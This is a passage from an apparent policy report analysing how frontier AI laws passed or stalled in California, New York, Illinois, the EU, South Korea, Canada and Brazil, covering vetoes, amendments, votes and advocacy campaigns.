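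A single select committee on AI would avoid some of this. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, had not ruled one out. The next month, Semafor reported that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions. Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Schumer hasn't said whether he wants one. More than two dozen House members have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with Beyer and Moran among its chairs. The caucus can help draft bills and explain incidents to colleagues, but it can't send a bill to the floor.

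Lieu may have more influence than the caucus. House Democrats elected him to their fourth-ranking post in November, so he will help set the new majority's agenda. He is drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure that would leave stronger state laws in place. He wanted Congress to pass the kill switch bill before the new members arrived, but had little time. If a bill reaches Trump in roughly the last ten days of a Congress, he can block it by not signing it, and Congress cannot override him.

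## How did California, New York and Illinois pass frontier AI laws?

Three states passed laws on frontier AI while Congress was still debating drafts. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December, and JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. California's example best shows when pressure becomes law, because Newsom had vetoed a tougher bill from the same senator a year earlier.

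### Two bills from one senator

Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. SB 1047, the earlier bill, would have restricted what developers could build and release, while SB 53 mostly requires them to publish what they do about safety. The comparison below draws largely on the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), which legislative staff prepared for senators before the final vote.

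| | SB 1047, vetoed 29 September 2024 | SB 53, signed 29 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Adopt one before training | Write, publish and follow one |
| Outside audits | Yes | No |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to switch models off | No such duty |
| Release | Illegal if the model poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Legal after a transparency report |
| Oversight | A new Board of Frontier Models | Existing state agencies |
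| Penalties | Liability for harm or imminent threats | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Floor votes | Senate 32–1, Assembly 49–15 | Senate 37–0, Assembly 59–7, Senate again 29–8 |
| Opponents | OpenAI, California Chamber of Commerce | The Chamber, TechNet and six other business groups |

California's SB 1047 applied to models that cost over $100 million to train or over $10 million to fine-tune, according to The Verge's report on the veto. The bill limited liability to models that a developer directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

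SB 1047 passed both houses of California's legislature by wide margins. The Senate approved it 32 to 1 in May 2024, according to LegiScan's *Votes*. The official record puts the Assembly vote at 48 to 16, though Senator Scott Wiener's office announced it as 49 to 15 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. The bill's fate still depended on Newsom, because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly, and the legislature has not overridden a governor for more than four decades.

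Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the public could get "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in risky settings or for critical decisions.

SB 53 does little to meet these objections. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its fuller duties apply only to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. It still leaves out small but dangerous models, and its duties don't depend on where a system is used. It does address Newsom's request for rules that could keep pace with the technology, by requiring the state's technology department to recommend updates every year. How much developers had to do and what they risked by failing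 had changed far more, and those changes probably mattered more to Newsom than the threshold did.

Newsom signed SB 53 despite opposition from the California Chamber of Commerce. The Chamber had also opposed SB 1047, and after he vetoed that bill, CalChamber (2024) thanked him and said it would have stifled innovation. Nearly 50 organisations supported SB 53, including trade unions, the University of California and several AI safety groups. Three weeks before he signed it, no leading AI developer was on the official list of supporters or opponents.

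SB 53 lost some support in the Senate after the Assembly expanded it. All ten Republican senators voted for the bill in May 2025, before the Assembly added the safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports that now make up most of the law. When the bill returned to the Senate in September, eight senators voted no, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. Only three senators had missed the May vote, so at least five of the eight must have switched sides.

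Republican support in the Assembly also fell. Plural Policy's *Vote on SB 53* (2025) shows that all three Republicans on the judiciary committee supported the bill on 1 July. After the amendments, 59 members voted for it, but only four of the Assembly's 20 Republicans were among them, going by the names in FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models*. Republican support in Illinois had shrunk in the same way for legislation on video interviews.

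### The governor's experts

When Newsom announced the veto, he said a group of experts would help the state develop "workable guardrails", according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court. Their final report came out in June 2025, after the Senate's unanimous vote and before the Assembly rewrote the bill. The report warned that evidence was growing for risks such as AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, and recommended a policy of "trust but verify".

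The report didn't endorse any bill, but SB 53 follows it closely. Secure AI Project, one of three campaign groups behind the bill, matched the bill's main provisions to the report's recommendations: published safety protocols, disclosure of tests before release, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. The report also recommended transparency about evaluations by outsiders as well as by developers, but SB 53 doesn't require companies to let any outsider test their models.

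This gave Newsom a way to change his position. He had written that a California law must rest on "empirical evidence and science", and experts he had chosen had now supplied some. It also gave Wiener a fairly clear guide to what the governor would sign. In the California Governor's Office announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), Wiener thanked Newsom for convening the group. Cuéllar, Li and Chayes said only that the law "moves us towards" their principles.

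Newsom and Wiener both had reasons to credit the experts, since it made the governor look consistent and the bill look well founded. Newsom might have signed a lighter bill without the experts, but it is hard to separate their influence from the effect of the lighter duties, which largely came from their report.

### What Wiener gave up

To get the bill signed, Wiener gave up nearly everything that would have let the state stop a dangerous model or hold its developer responsible for harm. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill, *SB 53*, described its approach as "very light-touch". Supporters told legislators that the bill's requirements were minimal compared with what large developers already did voluntarily. No company can be fined more than 0.2% of its annual revenue for a violation.

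The law still has some force, because a company now risks a penalty if it ignores its own published framework, which was previously only a promise. Large developers must also send the state's emergency office summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Those summaries could alert the state to dangers in unreleased models.

Wiener had made an earlier concession on SB 1047, dropping a proposed Frontier Model Division by August 2024. Ari Kagan, a start-up founder who supported the bill, told CalMatters (2024) that the change weakened it. Newsom still vetoed the bill in September. Kagan's company, Momentum, also supported SB 53.

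### New York's governor rewrites the bill

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, both Democrats, got the RAISE Act through New York's legislature in June 2025. Governor Hochul had until the end of the year to act on it. As MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains, New York governors can negotiate "chapter amendments", which are changes that legislative leaders agree to pass after the governor signs a bill. Hochul could therefore threaten to veto the bill unless its sponsors accepted a different version.

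New York Governor Kathy Hochul first proposed replacing the sponsors' entire bill with a text nearly identical to California's SB 53, City & State New York (2025) reported. For a time neither side would move, but legislative leaders then won some improvements. The final law requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, where California normally allows fifteen days, and it creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. These additions are fairly small, and the New York Law Journal (2025) judged that the law did not go substantively further than California's.

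Hochul signed the act on 19 December, even though Trump had issued his executive order against state AI laws the week before (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). The agreed changes became law on 27 March 2026. They narrowed the definition of a covered developer, cut the penalties and delayed enforcement until 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026). As in California, the fuller duties apply to companies with over $500 million in revenue. Andrews attributes the weaker text to pressure from the technology industry in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

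SB 53 weakened the New York sponsors' position. Without it, Hochul would have had to write and defend her own alternative. Instead, she could offer a law that California, the country's main AI state, had already adopted, and present the result as a common standard.

### Illinois adds auditors

Illinois legislators used the California and New York laws as a starting point and added to them. SB 315 closely follows the definitions and thresholds of those laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but it also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which neither of the other states does. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

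The audits Illinois requires are weaker than the Washington Examiner's headline, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, suggests. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the auditors check whether a developer complies with the act. Because the act is built on the California template, that largely means checking whether the company follows its own framework. An auditor could catch a company that skipped the safety tests it had promised, but might have to pass one that had promised very few. Even so, Illinois enacted part of what Newsom had vetoed less than two years before.

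The act also stops Illinois's cities and counties from regulating AI themselves, even though state legislators object when Congress overrides state laws.

### Deadlines and a single veto

New York and Illinois began their current two-year legislatures in January 2025, which gives the upper limits in the table.

| Law | Votes | Party support | Introduction to signature | Signature to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
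| SB 53 (California) | Senate 37–0, Assembly 59–7, Senate again 29–8 | First Senate vote: 27 Democrats and 10 Republicans in favour. Assembly: 55 Democrats and 4 Republicans in favour | 9 months | 3 months |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Passed both houses in June 2025 | Both lead sponsors were Democrats | Under 12 months | 12 months |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Senate 52–5, also passed the House | At least 12 of 19 Republican senators in favour | At most 18 months | 6 months (18 for audits) |

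*Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements* (2026) reports that 52 Illinois senators voted for the bill. Democrats hold 40 of the 59 seats, so at least 12 of those senators must have been Republicans.

All three laws took far less time than Britain has spent on a bill that ministers have yet to introduce. Legislators in each state could bring a bill to a vote without asking the governor for time, though they still needed their own leaders' consent. In California the appropriations committees twice placed SB 53 on the "suspense file", where costly bills wait for a single hearing and many fail. SB 53 could have failed there too, because the state's justice department expected to need about $2 million a year and eight staff to enforce it.

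California's legislators and governor then had to decide by fixed deadlines. The Assembly amended SB 53 on 5 September 2025, near the end of that year's session, and both houses had approved the new text by 13 September. Legislators suspended three of their procedural rules to pass it in time. Governor Newsom had vetoed the earlier bill, SB 1047, one day before his deadline for acting on it.

A deadline can also produce a veto, but campaigners can use the stated reasons in their next attempt. Newsom had to explain his veto in writing, and in the same message he agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. Wiener had a new bill ready in just over three months. British ministers have never had to explain such a refusal, because they could leave their own bill unwritten without rejecting it.

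Because the governor alone holds the veto, a bill's sponsor knows whom to satisfy. That probably speeds up bargaining, but it also lets the governor demand a lot. In California and New York, the final law was much closer to what the governor wanted than to what the sponsors first proposed.

A state that copies another state's law avoids most of the drafting. Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and within ten months two had used it. Lawyers disagree about how consistent the resulting laws are. Levi and colleagues see an "emerging patchwork", while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three laws "essentially a national framework". The second description is more accurate on frontier safety, because the laws share their main definitions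 and a developer can meet most of their requirements with one set of documents.

### Was it only Democrats passing weak laws?

Democrats held the governor's office and both legislative chambers in all three states. One-party control seems to have made these laws easier to pass, and no state with divided government has passed one. But it doesn't explain why these states acted and others didn't. Democrats had just as firm control of California in 2024, when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. They also controlled about a dozen other states that had not passed such a law when Pritzker signed Illinois's. In Britain, Labour has a large majority at Westminster but has not produced a bill.

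The weakness of the final texts better explains why the laws passed. Newsom vetoed the strong bill and signed the mild one, and Hochul accepted the RAISE Act only after cutting it back. Illinois is a partial exception, because SB 315 is the strictest of the three laws and still won the votes of most Republican senators. But its audits do not begin until 2028, and like the other two laws, it gives the state no power to block a model's release. On this evidence, a state campaign for a licensing system should expect a veto or a rewrite, while a campaign for disclosure could have a law within a year.

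The political situation changed along with the bill's text between Newsom's veto in September 2024 and his signing of SB 53 in September 2025, so the California comparison can't show how much the text alone mattered. In 2024 Newsom could point to the federal AI Safety Institute, which was preparing guidance on national security risks. By the time he signed SB 53, Trump was president and Congress had tried to ban state AI laws altogether, and the governor's office complained of "the failure of the federal government" to act. Both times, Newsom said that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were based in California, which he gave as a reason for care in the veto message and as a reason for the state to lead a year later.

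Before the veto, Wiener told CalMatters that he probably wouldn't have proposed SB 1047 if Congress had regulated AI safety. When Pritzker signed the Illinois bill, he said that Congress and the president should be passing similar laws but had been unwilling, Capitol News Illinois reported. If Congress had passed even a modest law in 2024, these three state bills might never have existed.

### State legislators lobby Congress

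While Wiener's second bill was moving through the legislature, Congress was considering the ten-year moratorium that would have stopped California from enforcing it. On 3 June 2025, 260 legislators from all 50 states sent Congress a letter opposing the moratorium. MacKenzie, in *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*, counts 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent. The organisers probably did some arranging to get such an even split, but they still had to find 130 Republicans willing to oppose a measure from their own party's leaders in the House.

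The lead signatories were Brandon Guffey, a Republican from South Carolina, and Liz Larson, a Democrat from South Dakota. Guffey was an awkward opponent for the White House because Trump had praised him a month earlier for his work on the Take It Down Act, a federal law against publishing intimate images without consent. Five advocacy groups organised the letter, according to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. One of them, Encode, was also among the groups behind SB 53. On the day the letter came out, legislators of both parties from Texas, Virginia and Utah spoke in Washington against the moratorium, as Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers Oppose Ban on State AI Laws* (2025) reported.

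The letter argued mainly that states could respond to new problems faster than Congress, that their laws could serve as models for federal ones, and that Congress had failed for years to act on privacy and social media. Its examples were scams against the elderly, online threats to young people and the effects of AI on workers and artists. A Republican could sign it without wanting any rules on frontier models, so it is better evidence of support for state powers than for laws like SB 53.

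The Senate deleted the moratorium four weeks later, but governors and attorneys general had also lobbied for its removal, so it is unclear how much the letter contributed. When House leaders tried to put pre-emption into the defence bill that November, over 290 state legislators signed another letter opposing it, according to MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*. The 2026 letter against Obernolte and Trahan's three-year freeze had fewer signatories, perhaps because their draft offered federal rules for developers in return.

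## Why have some national AI bills passed and others stalled?

The European Union, South Korea, Canada and Brazil have each tried to pass a single law on AI in general, a larger task than the American states took on. The EU and South Korea succeeded. Canada's bill died in its third year, and Brazil's has passed one chamber and is pending in the other.

| Bill | Introduced | Outcome | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
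| EU AI Act | April 2021 | Final vote in May 2024 | 37 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | May 2024, after a failed attempt that began in July 2020 | Passed in December 2024 | 7, or 53 from the first attempt |
| Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | June 2022 | Died in January 2025 | 31 |
| Brazil's bill 2338/2023 | May 2023 | Passed the Senate in December 2024, still in the lower house two years later | 19 to the Senate vote, 43 so far |

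### The EU adds rules for models its first draft left out

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT came out. Its draft regulated uses of AI, banning a few, such as social scoring by public authorities, and setting strict rules for "high-risk" ones, such as software that ranks job applicants. General-purpose models fitted badly into this scheme because they have no single use, and the draft had no separate rules for them.

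Only the Commission can propose an EU law in nearly all cases, so Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) could not have started the act themselves. But they can rewrite a proposal, and it becomes law only if they agree on a text with the Council, where the 27 national governments vote. Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, led the work in Parliament. In June 2023 MEPs voted by 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, for a version with duties for the developers of "foundation models", their term for general-purpose models. Developers would have to assess and reduce foreseeable risks and register their models with the EU. Developers of models that generate text or images would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used to train them.

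That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers write their own codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha were young companies that hoped to compete with the Americans. The three governments needed only one more to block the act. It had to win the votes of 55% of member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. The three countries have about 47% of the population, so the others could not reach 65% without them, but EU rules require at least four governments to block a law.

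Negotiators for the two sides reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. Under the deal, all developers of general-purpose models would have to document them and publish a summary of the training material. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations would be presumed to pose a "systemic risk", and their developers would also have to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The three governments got their codes, but companies could use them only to show that they were complying with binding duties. Breaking those duties can cost a company 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. MEPs made concessions elsewhere, most visibly by accepting exceptions to the ban they had wanted on live facial recognition by the police.

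The coming election helped force the deal. Voters would choose a new Parliament in June 2024, and lawyers and translators needed months to prepare the text for a final vote before then. If negotiators had missed that deadline, a new Parliament could have resumed work on the act, but with different negotiators and probably less enthusiasm. Parliament approved the final text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the Council approved it in May.

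The MEPs who wanted rules for frontier models had a bill from the executive that they could amend, which British backbenchers still lack. The MEPs also had a veto, so although the French, German and Italian governments could have prevented a law, they couldn't get the rest of the act without giving MEPs something on general-purpose models.

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and a year later the Commission could fine companies for breaking them. The high-risk rules, which had been in the act from the beginning, were due to start in August 2026 for most uses, but European standards bodies were late with the technical standards that companies needed. Governments had also become more worried about competing with the United States. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules would have started.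 Most high-risk uses now have until December 2027, and AI built into products such as medical devices has until August 2028.

Agreeing on the high-risk rules took three years, and postponing them took eight months. A campaign that wins a statute therefore has to keep defending it until the duties start, and a longer wait gives opponents more time. But the law that postponed the rules also tightened regulation by banning AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent, or sexual images of children.

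### South Korea merges nineteen bills

South Korea's National Assembly has a single chamber, and any ten of its members can introduce a bill. Members began proposing AI laws in July 2020. A subcommittee merged seven of them in February 2023, but civil society groups objected to its principle that companies could release AI first and face regulation afterwards. The merged bill got no further and lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024.

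Members of both main parties began introducing AI bills again as soon as the new Assembly opened. By the autumn there were 19, and in November the science committee merged them into one. The merger gave the bills' sponsors a share in the result. It also meant that one committee had settled most of the disagreements before the whole Assembly voted, whereas the EU needed formal negotiations between two institutions.

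South Korea's AI Basic Act faced so little opposition that it passed during a political crisis. The agreement on it predated the crisis, since the committee had approved the text a week before President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024. The National Assembly voted down martial law within hours and impeached Yoon eleven days later. On 26 December it passed the AI act by 260 votes to one, with three abstentions, and the next day it impeached the acting president too. The acting president had vetoed six opposition-backed bills a week earlier, but the AI act was promulgated in January 2025.

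Much of the act promotes the industry by supporting research, training data and data centres, which made it easier for both parties to vote for. Its duties are fairly light. Companies must label AI-generated content and take precautions with "high-impact" uses, such as medical care and lending. Developers of the largest models must also assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. The government's decree limits this last duty to models that were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and that meet further conditions.

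South Korea's act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is trivial for a frontier developer. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so no company had been fined by December 2026. The Korean vote does show that a legislature can act quickly, as British campaigners argue, but the law they want is much tougher.

### How Canada's bill died

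Canada began early, in June 2022, when the innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, introduced Bill C-27. The third part of the bill was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The other two parts would have replaced the country's privacy law for businesses and created a tribunal to hear appeals.

The AI part was short. It placed duties on "high-impact systems" but left the main question, which systems those were, to later regulations. An official in the minister's own department would have enforced it, though that department was also supposed to promote the industry. The government had introduced it without consulting the public. In the autumn of 2023, Champagne tried to fix the bill by proposing a list of high-impact uses and new duties for general-purpose systems. By then a Commons committee was already hearing witnesses on the original text, and its members complained that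 they were studying a bill the minister planned to rewrite.

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told the Commons industry committee in March 2026 that the bill "always felt like a rushed response" to pressure to do something about AI. He also said that it largely copied a European approach that had failed to win broad support elsewhere (Geist 2026, *Setting Canada's AI Policy Priorities*). The first criticism fits the history well. The second is less convincing for the bill as introduced, which had far less detail than the EU's draft, though Champagne's amendments brought the two closer.

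In Canada, putting AI and privacy in the same bill badly hurt the AI part's chances of becoming law. The Speaker allowed MPs to vote on the AI part separately at second reading, and they approved both parts in April 2023, but both then went to the same committee. The committee began its clause-by-clause review a year later, starting with privacy, and never reached AI. The Liberals had no majority, so they could not make the process go faster. From September 2024, a Conservative protest over government documents also blocked almost all other business in the Commons. On 6 January 2025, Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign as prime minister and ended the session, which killed the bill.

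The bill could stall with almost nobody voting against AI regulation. A separate AI bill would still have had the same vague definitions, and might have been blocked in the chamber in the same way. But it would have reached the committee about a year earlier, and critics of the privacy tribunal would have had no reason to hold it up.

### Hearings without a bill

Since the autumn of 2025, Canadian parliamentarians have heard far more about superintelligence than they did when they had an AI bill before them. At least five committees have taken evidence on AI, two in the Commons and three in the Senate. Geoffrey Hinton appeared before the Senate's social affairs committee on 26 February 2026 (Senate of Canada, 2026), and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, appeared alongside Geist in March. ControlAI says it has testified to four committees, including the Senate's transport and communications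 committee, where the Senate of Canada transcript lists its American director, Connor Leahy, alongside a professor of cybersecurity law.

ControlAI's founder claims in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* that the campaign's work "led to a series of hearings" (Andrea, 2026). The dates suggest it had a smaller role, at least in starting them. The Commons ethics committee ordered its study of AI and its regulation on 17 September 2025, according to the House of Commons of Canada's *Evidence* (2026). ControlAI had been briefing Canadian lawmakers for about nine months by May 2026, according to lgonza, so it had probably been at work for only a few weeks when the committee ordered the study. The briefings more plausibly influenced which witnesses the committee called and how much time it gave to superintelligence.

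One employee, the former AI researcher Samuel Buteau, leads ControlAI's work in Canada. By ControlAI's count, the campaign briefed more than 120 MPs and senators in just over nine months, and Buteau alone met 34 in February 2026. The resulting statement goes further than the British one by calling for Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime that would prohibit the development of superintelligence. It doesn't call for a Canadian law on frontier AI. The prime minister could start such negotiations without a vote in Parliament.

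ControlAI lists 12 individual supporters and one MP who signed for the whole Bloc Québécois, which favours Quebec's independence. More than 30 MPs and senators backed the launch, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*. The Bloc won 22 seats in 2025, so its single entry probably accounts for most of that total.

Of the eight MPs who signed as individuals, four are Conservatives, three are Liberals who have served in the cabinet, and one is an independent. Conservatives are much better represented than on the British list, which suggests that the British campaign leans left more because of British politics than because of the subject. But even counting every Bloc MP, the number of signatories is only about a quarter of the number briefed, compared with nearly half in Britain. The Canadian request is newer and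 more demanding, and either difference could explain the lower rate.

The committees' reports have been broad. The Senate of Canada's *Eleventh Report* (2026) describes the social affairs committee's interim report, tabled in June 2026, as being about "a human-centred approach". The human rights committee, one of the committees that heard from ControlAI, focused its summary on jobs, workplace surveillance and discrimination, according to the Senate of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Witnesses can put extinction on a committee's agenda, but committee members decide what goes into the report.

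Ministers chose a narrower bill. Bill C-34, introduced on 10 June 2026, would give the companies behind AI chatbots a duty to act responsibly. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, whose group AI Governance and Safety Canada had testified to the ethics committee, called it a good first step but thought its effect would depend on details still to be settled (Ridder, 2026, *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation*). Three months earlier, Geist had advised against adding chatbots to online safety law because regulating private conversations could weaken privacy. He wanted Parliament to update privacy law and pass an AI Transparency Act.

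The Canadian government has preferred to address frontier AI through diplomacy and spending. In September 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney signed a statement with 19 other countries, which said that frontier models pose "serious risks to safety and security" if poorly managed. The signatories wanted UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards and verify compliance, Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*. This partly meets what ControlAI's supporters asked for, though the quoted passages don't call for a prohibition. Carney has also proposed a "technology stability board", modelled on the international body that monitors the financial system. On 3 December, days after an apparent AI-enabled attack on federal computer systems, AI minister Evan Solomon said the board had become more urgent, but wouldn't say whether it would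 definitely go ahead, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

Canada's government is funding AI safety, but it may invest far more in an AI developer. Its national strategy gave $50 million to the Canadian AI Safety Institute, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026), and it is putting $150 million into Bengio's project to build safer AI. The government plans to buy a stake of up to $1.6 billion in Cohere, a Canadian developer, according to Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026). Owning part of Cohere would give it another reason to be careful about regulating the company.

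Legree (2026) reports in *MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament’s agenda* that MPs of several parties are now interested in a permanent Commons committee on AI. Such a committee might have spared the AI part of Bill C-27 its long wait behind the privacy part. But it can't do much about frontier AI until ministers, or a member with a place in the queue for private members' bills, give it a bill to study.

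### Brazil's bill waits in the second chamber

Rodrigo Pacheco, who introduced Brazil's AI bill in May 2023, was president of the Senate and could decide what senators voted on. Like the EU's act, the bill sorts AI systems by risk, banning some uses and imposing heavier duties on others. The high-risk list includes traffic control, water and electricity supply, school admissions, recruitment, medical diagnosis and criminal investigation. Exame's *Marco Legal da Inteligência Artificial (PL 2338)* (2026) notes that the bill would apply to companies that use AI as well as those that develop it, so banks, insurers and employers have an interest in the wording. The Senate's version also requires payment for copyrighted works used in training.

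Brazil's Senate passed the country's AI bill on 10 December 2024 after removing one of the most contentious parts, which treated the systems that social media platforms use to recommend and distribute content as high-risk. Eduardo Gomes, the senator in charge of the text, said the parties had agreed to drop this so that the bill could go to a vote, according to Gazeta's *Senado aprova regras para uso da inteligência artificial*. Gomes belonged to the main opposition party and Rodrigo Pacheco, the Senate president who had introduced the bill, did not, so the bill had senior supporters from more than one party.

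The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, received the bill in early 2025 and set up a special committee. Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the rapporteur responsible for the Chamber's text, planned to finish by the end of that year but missed the date. He decided to remove the Senate's risk categories and let regulators decide what counts as high-risk. He argued in Folha de Pernambuco's *Relator do projeto de IA propõe deixar classificação de risco de sistemas* that a technology that is risky today may not be tomorrow. His argument is reasonable, but the change would reopen the part of the bill on which most of the duties depend. Critics attacked Canada's bill for leaving the same decision to regulators.

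In late May 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, rejected calls to wait until 2027 and said Parliament "can't delay this debate any longer". He expected the report on 9 June and hoped for progress by the end of June (TNOnline, *Câmara vai votar a IA, diz Motta*). On 9 June he postponed the vote. The text was still being written, and he wanted an agreement with the Senate first (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*).

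Brazil's legislative rules probably explain his caution. Because the bill began in the Senate, it must return there if deputies change it, and senators can then reject the changes and send their own version to the president for signature. The Chamber could spend months on a new text only for the Senate to discard it. The October general election also took up much of the rest of the year. PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) reported in August that Ribeiro was still promoting the bill during the campaign, but by early December the Chamber had apparently not voted.

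The bill can still pass. The Chamber normally shelves unfinished bills when its four-year term ends, but it exempts those that came from the Senate. This protects the bill from lapsing as Canada's did, and it also means legislators can wait another year without losing it.

### What separates the cases

| | EU | South Korea | Canada | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controlled the agenda | Commission proposed, Parliament and Council set the pace | Assembly leaders and committee | Ministers, without a majority | President of each chamber |
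| Whose agreement it needed | Parliament, and governments with 65% of the population | Assembly, and a president who could veto | Both houses, including some opposition MPs | Both chambers, and a president who could veto |
| Deadline | Election in June 2024 | None before 2028 | None known in advance | None |
| Breadth | Most uses of AI, and general-purpose models | Industrial support and light duties | AI and two privacy acts | Most uses of AI, and copyright |
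| What legislators changed | Added duties for general-purpose models | Wrote and merged the bills | Nothing in the AI part | Senate dropped the platform clause, and the Chamber's rapporteur wants to drop the risk list |

The number of veto players doesn't reliably predict which bills pass. The EU's act needed more separate agreements than any of the others and still passed, while Canada's bill needed few and stalled. Agenda control doesn't explain the outcomes either, because someone who controls the agenda can stop a bill alone but needs allies to pass one. Champagne's government decided when the Commons debated C-27, and Motta controls what the Chamber votes on, but neither could produce a text that enough people accepted.

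How broad a bill is seems to affect its chances less than the other issues tied to it. The EU's act was the broadest of the four, and it passed. Canada's AI rules were narrower, but they were tied to a privacy law that had its own opponents and could not advance faster than that law did. Brazil's bill involves a dispute over copyright, and Labour ministers in Britain added copyright to their own planned bill in 2025.

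A known deadline helped the EU pass its AI Act, because everyone involved wanted to finish before it. South Korea passed its law without a deadline. Canada's bill faced an end date, but nobody knew in advance when it would come, so it put no pressure on anyone to compromise.

In both successful cases, the people who could block the bill settled on one text in one negotiation, which is the clearest difference from the cases that stalled. The Korean committee merged 19 bills before the vote, and MEPs and governments bargained face to face in December 2023. The Canadian committee never got to the AI clauses. Brazil's two chambers have each worked on their own version, and Motta was still looking for an agreement between them 18 months after the Senate voted. But with only four cases and five questions, the answer to at least one question was likely to match the outcomes by chance, and a bill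 may attract serious negotiators because it is already likely to pass.

A second Brazilian bill, which would give the competition authority power over the largest digital platforms, is a useful check because it went through the same Chamber. The government sent it to Congress in September 2025. Estado de Minas' *Câmara adia novamente votação do projeto de lei de mercados digitais* (2026) reports that the bill was a priority for President Lula and that the Chamber had granted it urgent status, which allowed a vote without waiting for a committee. Motta postponed the vote twice in November while the rapporteur negotiated with the parties and with business. Deputies passed the bill by 311 to 160 on 3 December 2026, according to Jornal do Brasil's *Câmara aprova projeto que cria regras para big techs e mercado digital* (2026).

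Deputies were therefore willing to regulate powerful technology companies over strong objections, and soon after an election. The platform bill was narrower than the AI bill, since it can apply only to companies with at least R$50 billion in worldwide revenue and R$5 billion in Brazil. The rapporteur had also raised the number of criteria a company must meet from four to six. The executive sponsored the platform bill and kept pressing for a vote, whereas the AI bill's original sponsor no longer presides over the Senate. But so far the platform bill has passed only one chamber, as the AI bill had two years earlier.

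Timing is the main rival explanation. The EU and South Korea passed their AI laws before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. The two bills that had not passed by then have not become law, and the British government had not introduced its own. According to the Canadian Press report on CityNews, warnings about AI largely faded as Trump's administration took office and countries including Canada turned to the technology's economic benefits. Even the EU then postponed part of its act. American opposition may help explain why Trudeau's successor didn't revive Canada's bill, but it didn't kill the bill, which had been stuck for months before Trudeau resigned.

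## How much does lobbying by AI companies decide?

When a government puts off regulating AI companies, their lobbying is an obvious possible reason. The companies meet ministers far more often than their critics do, and in the United States their executives and investors also fund election campaigns. The meetings and spending are fairly easy to count, but their effect is harder to show. The side that spent more lost the most expensive election fight over AI so far.

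### Who gets to see ministers

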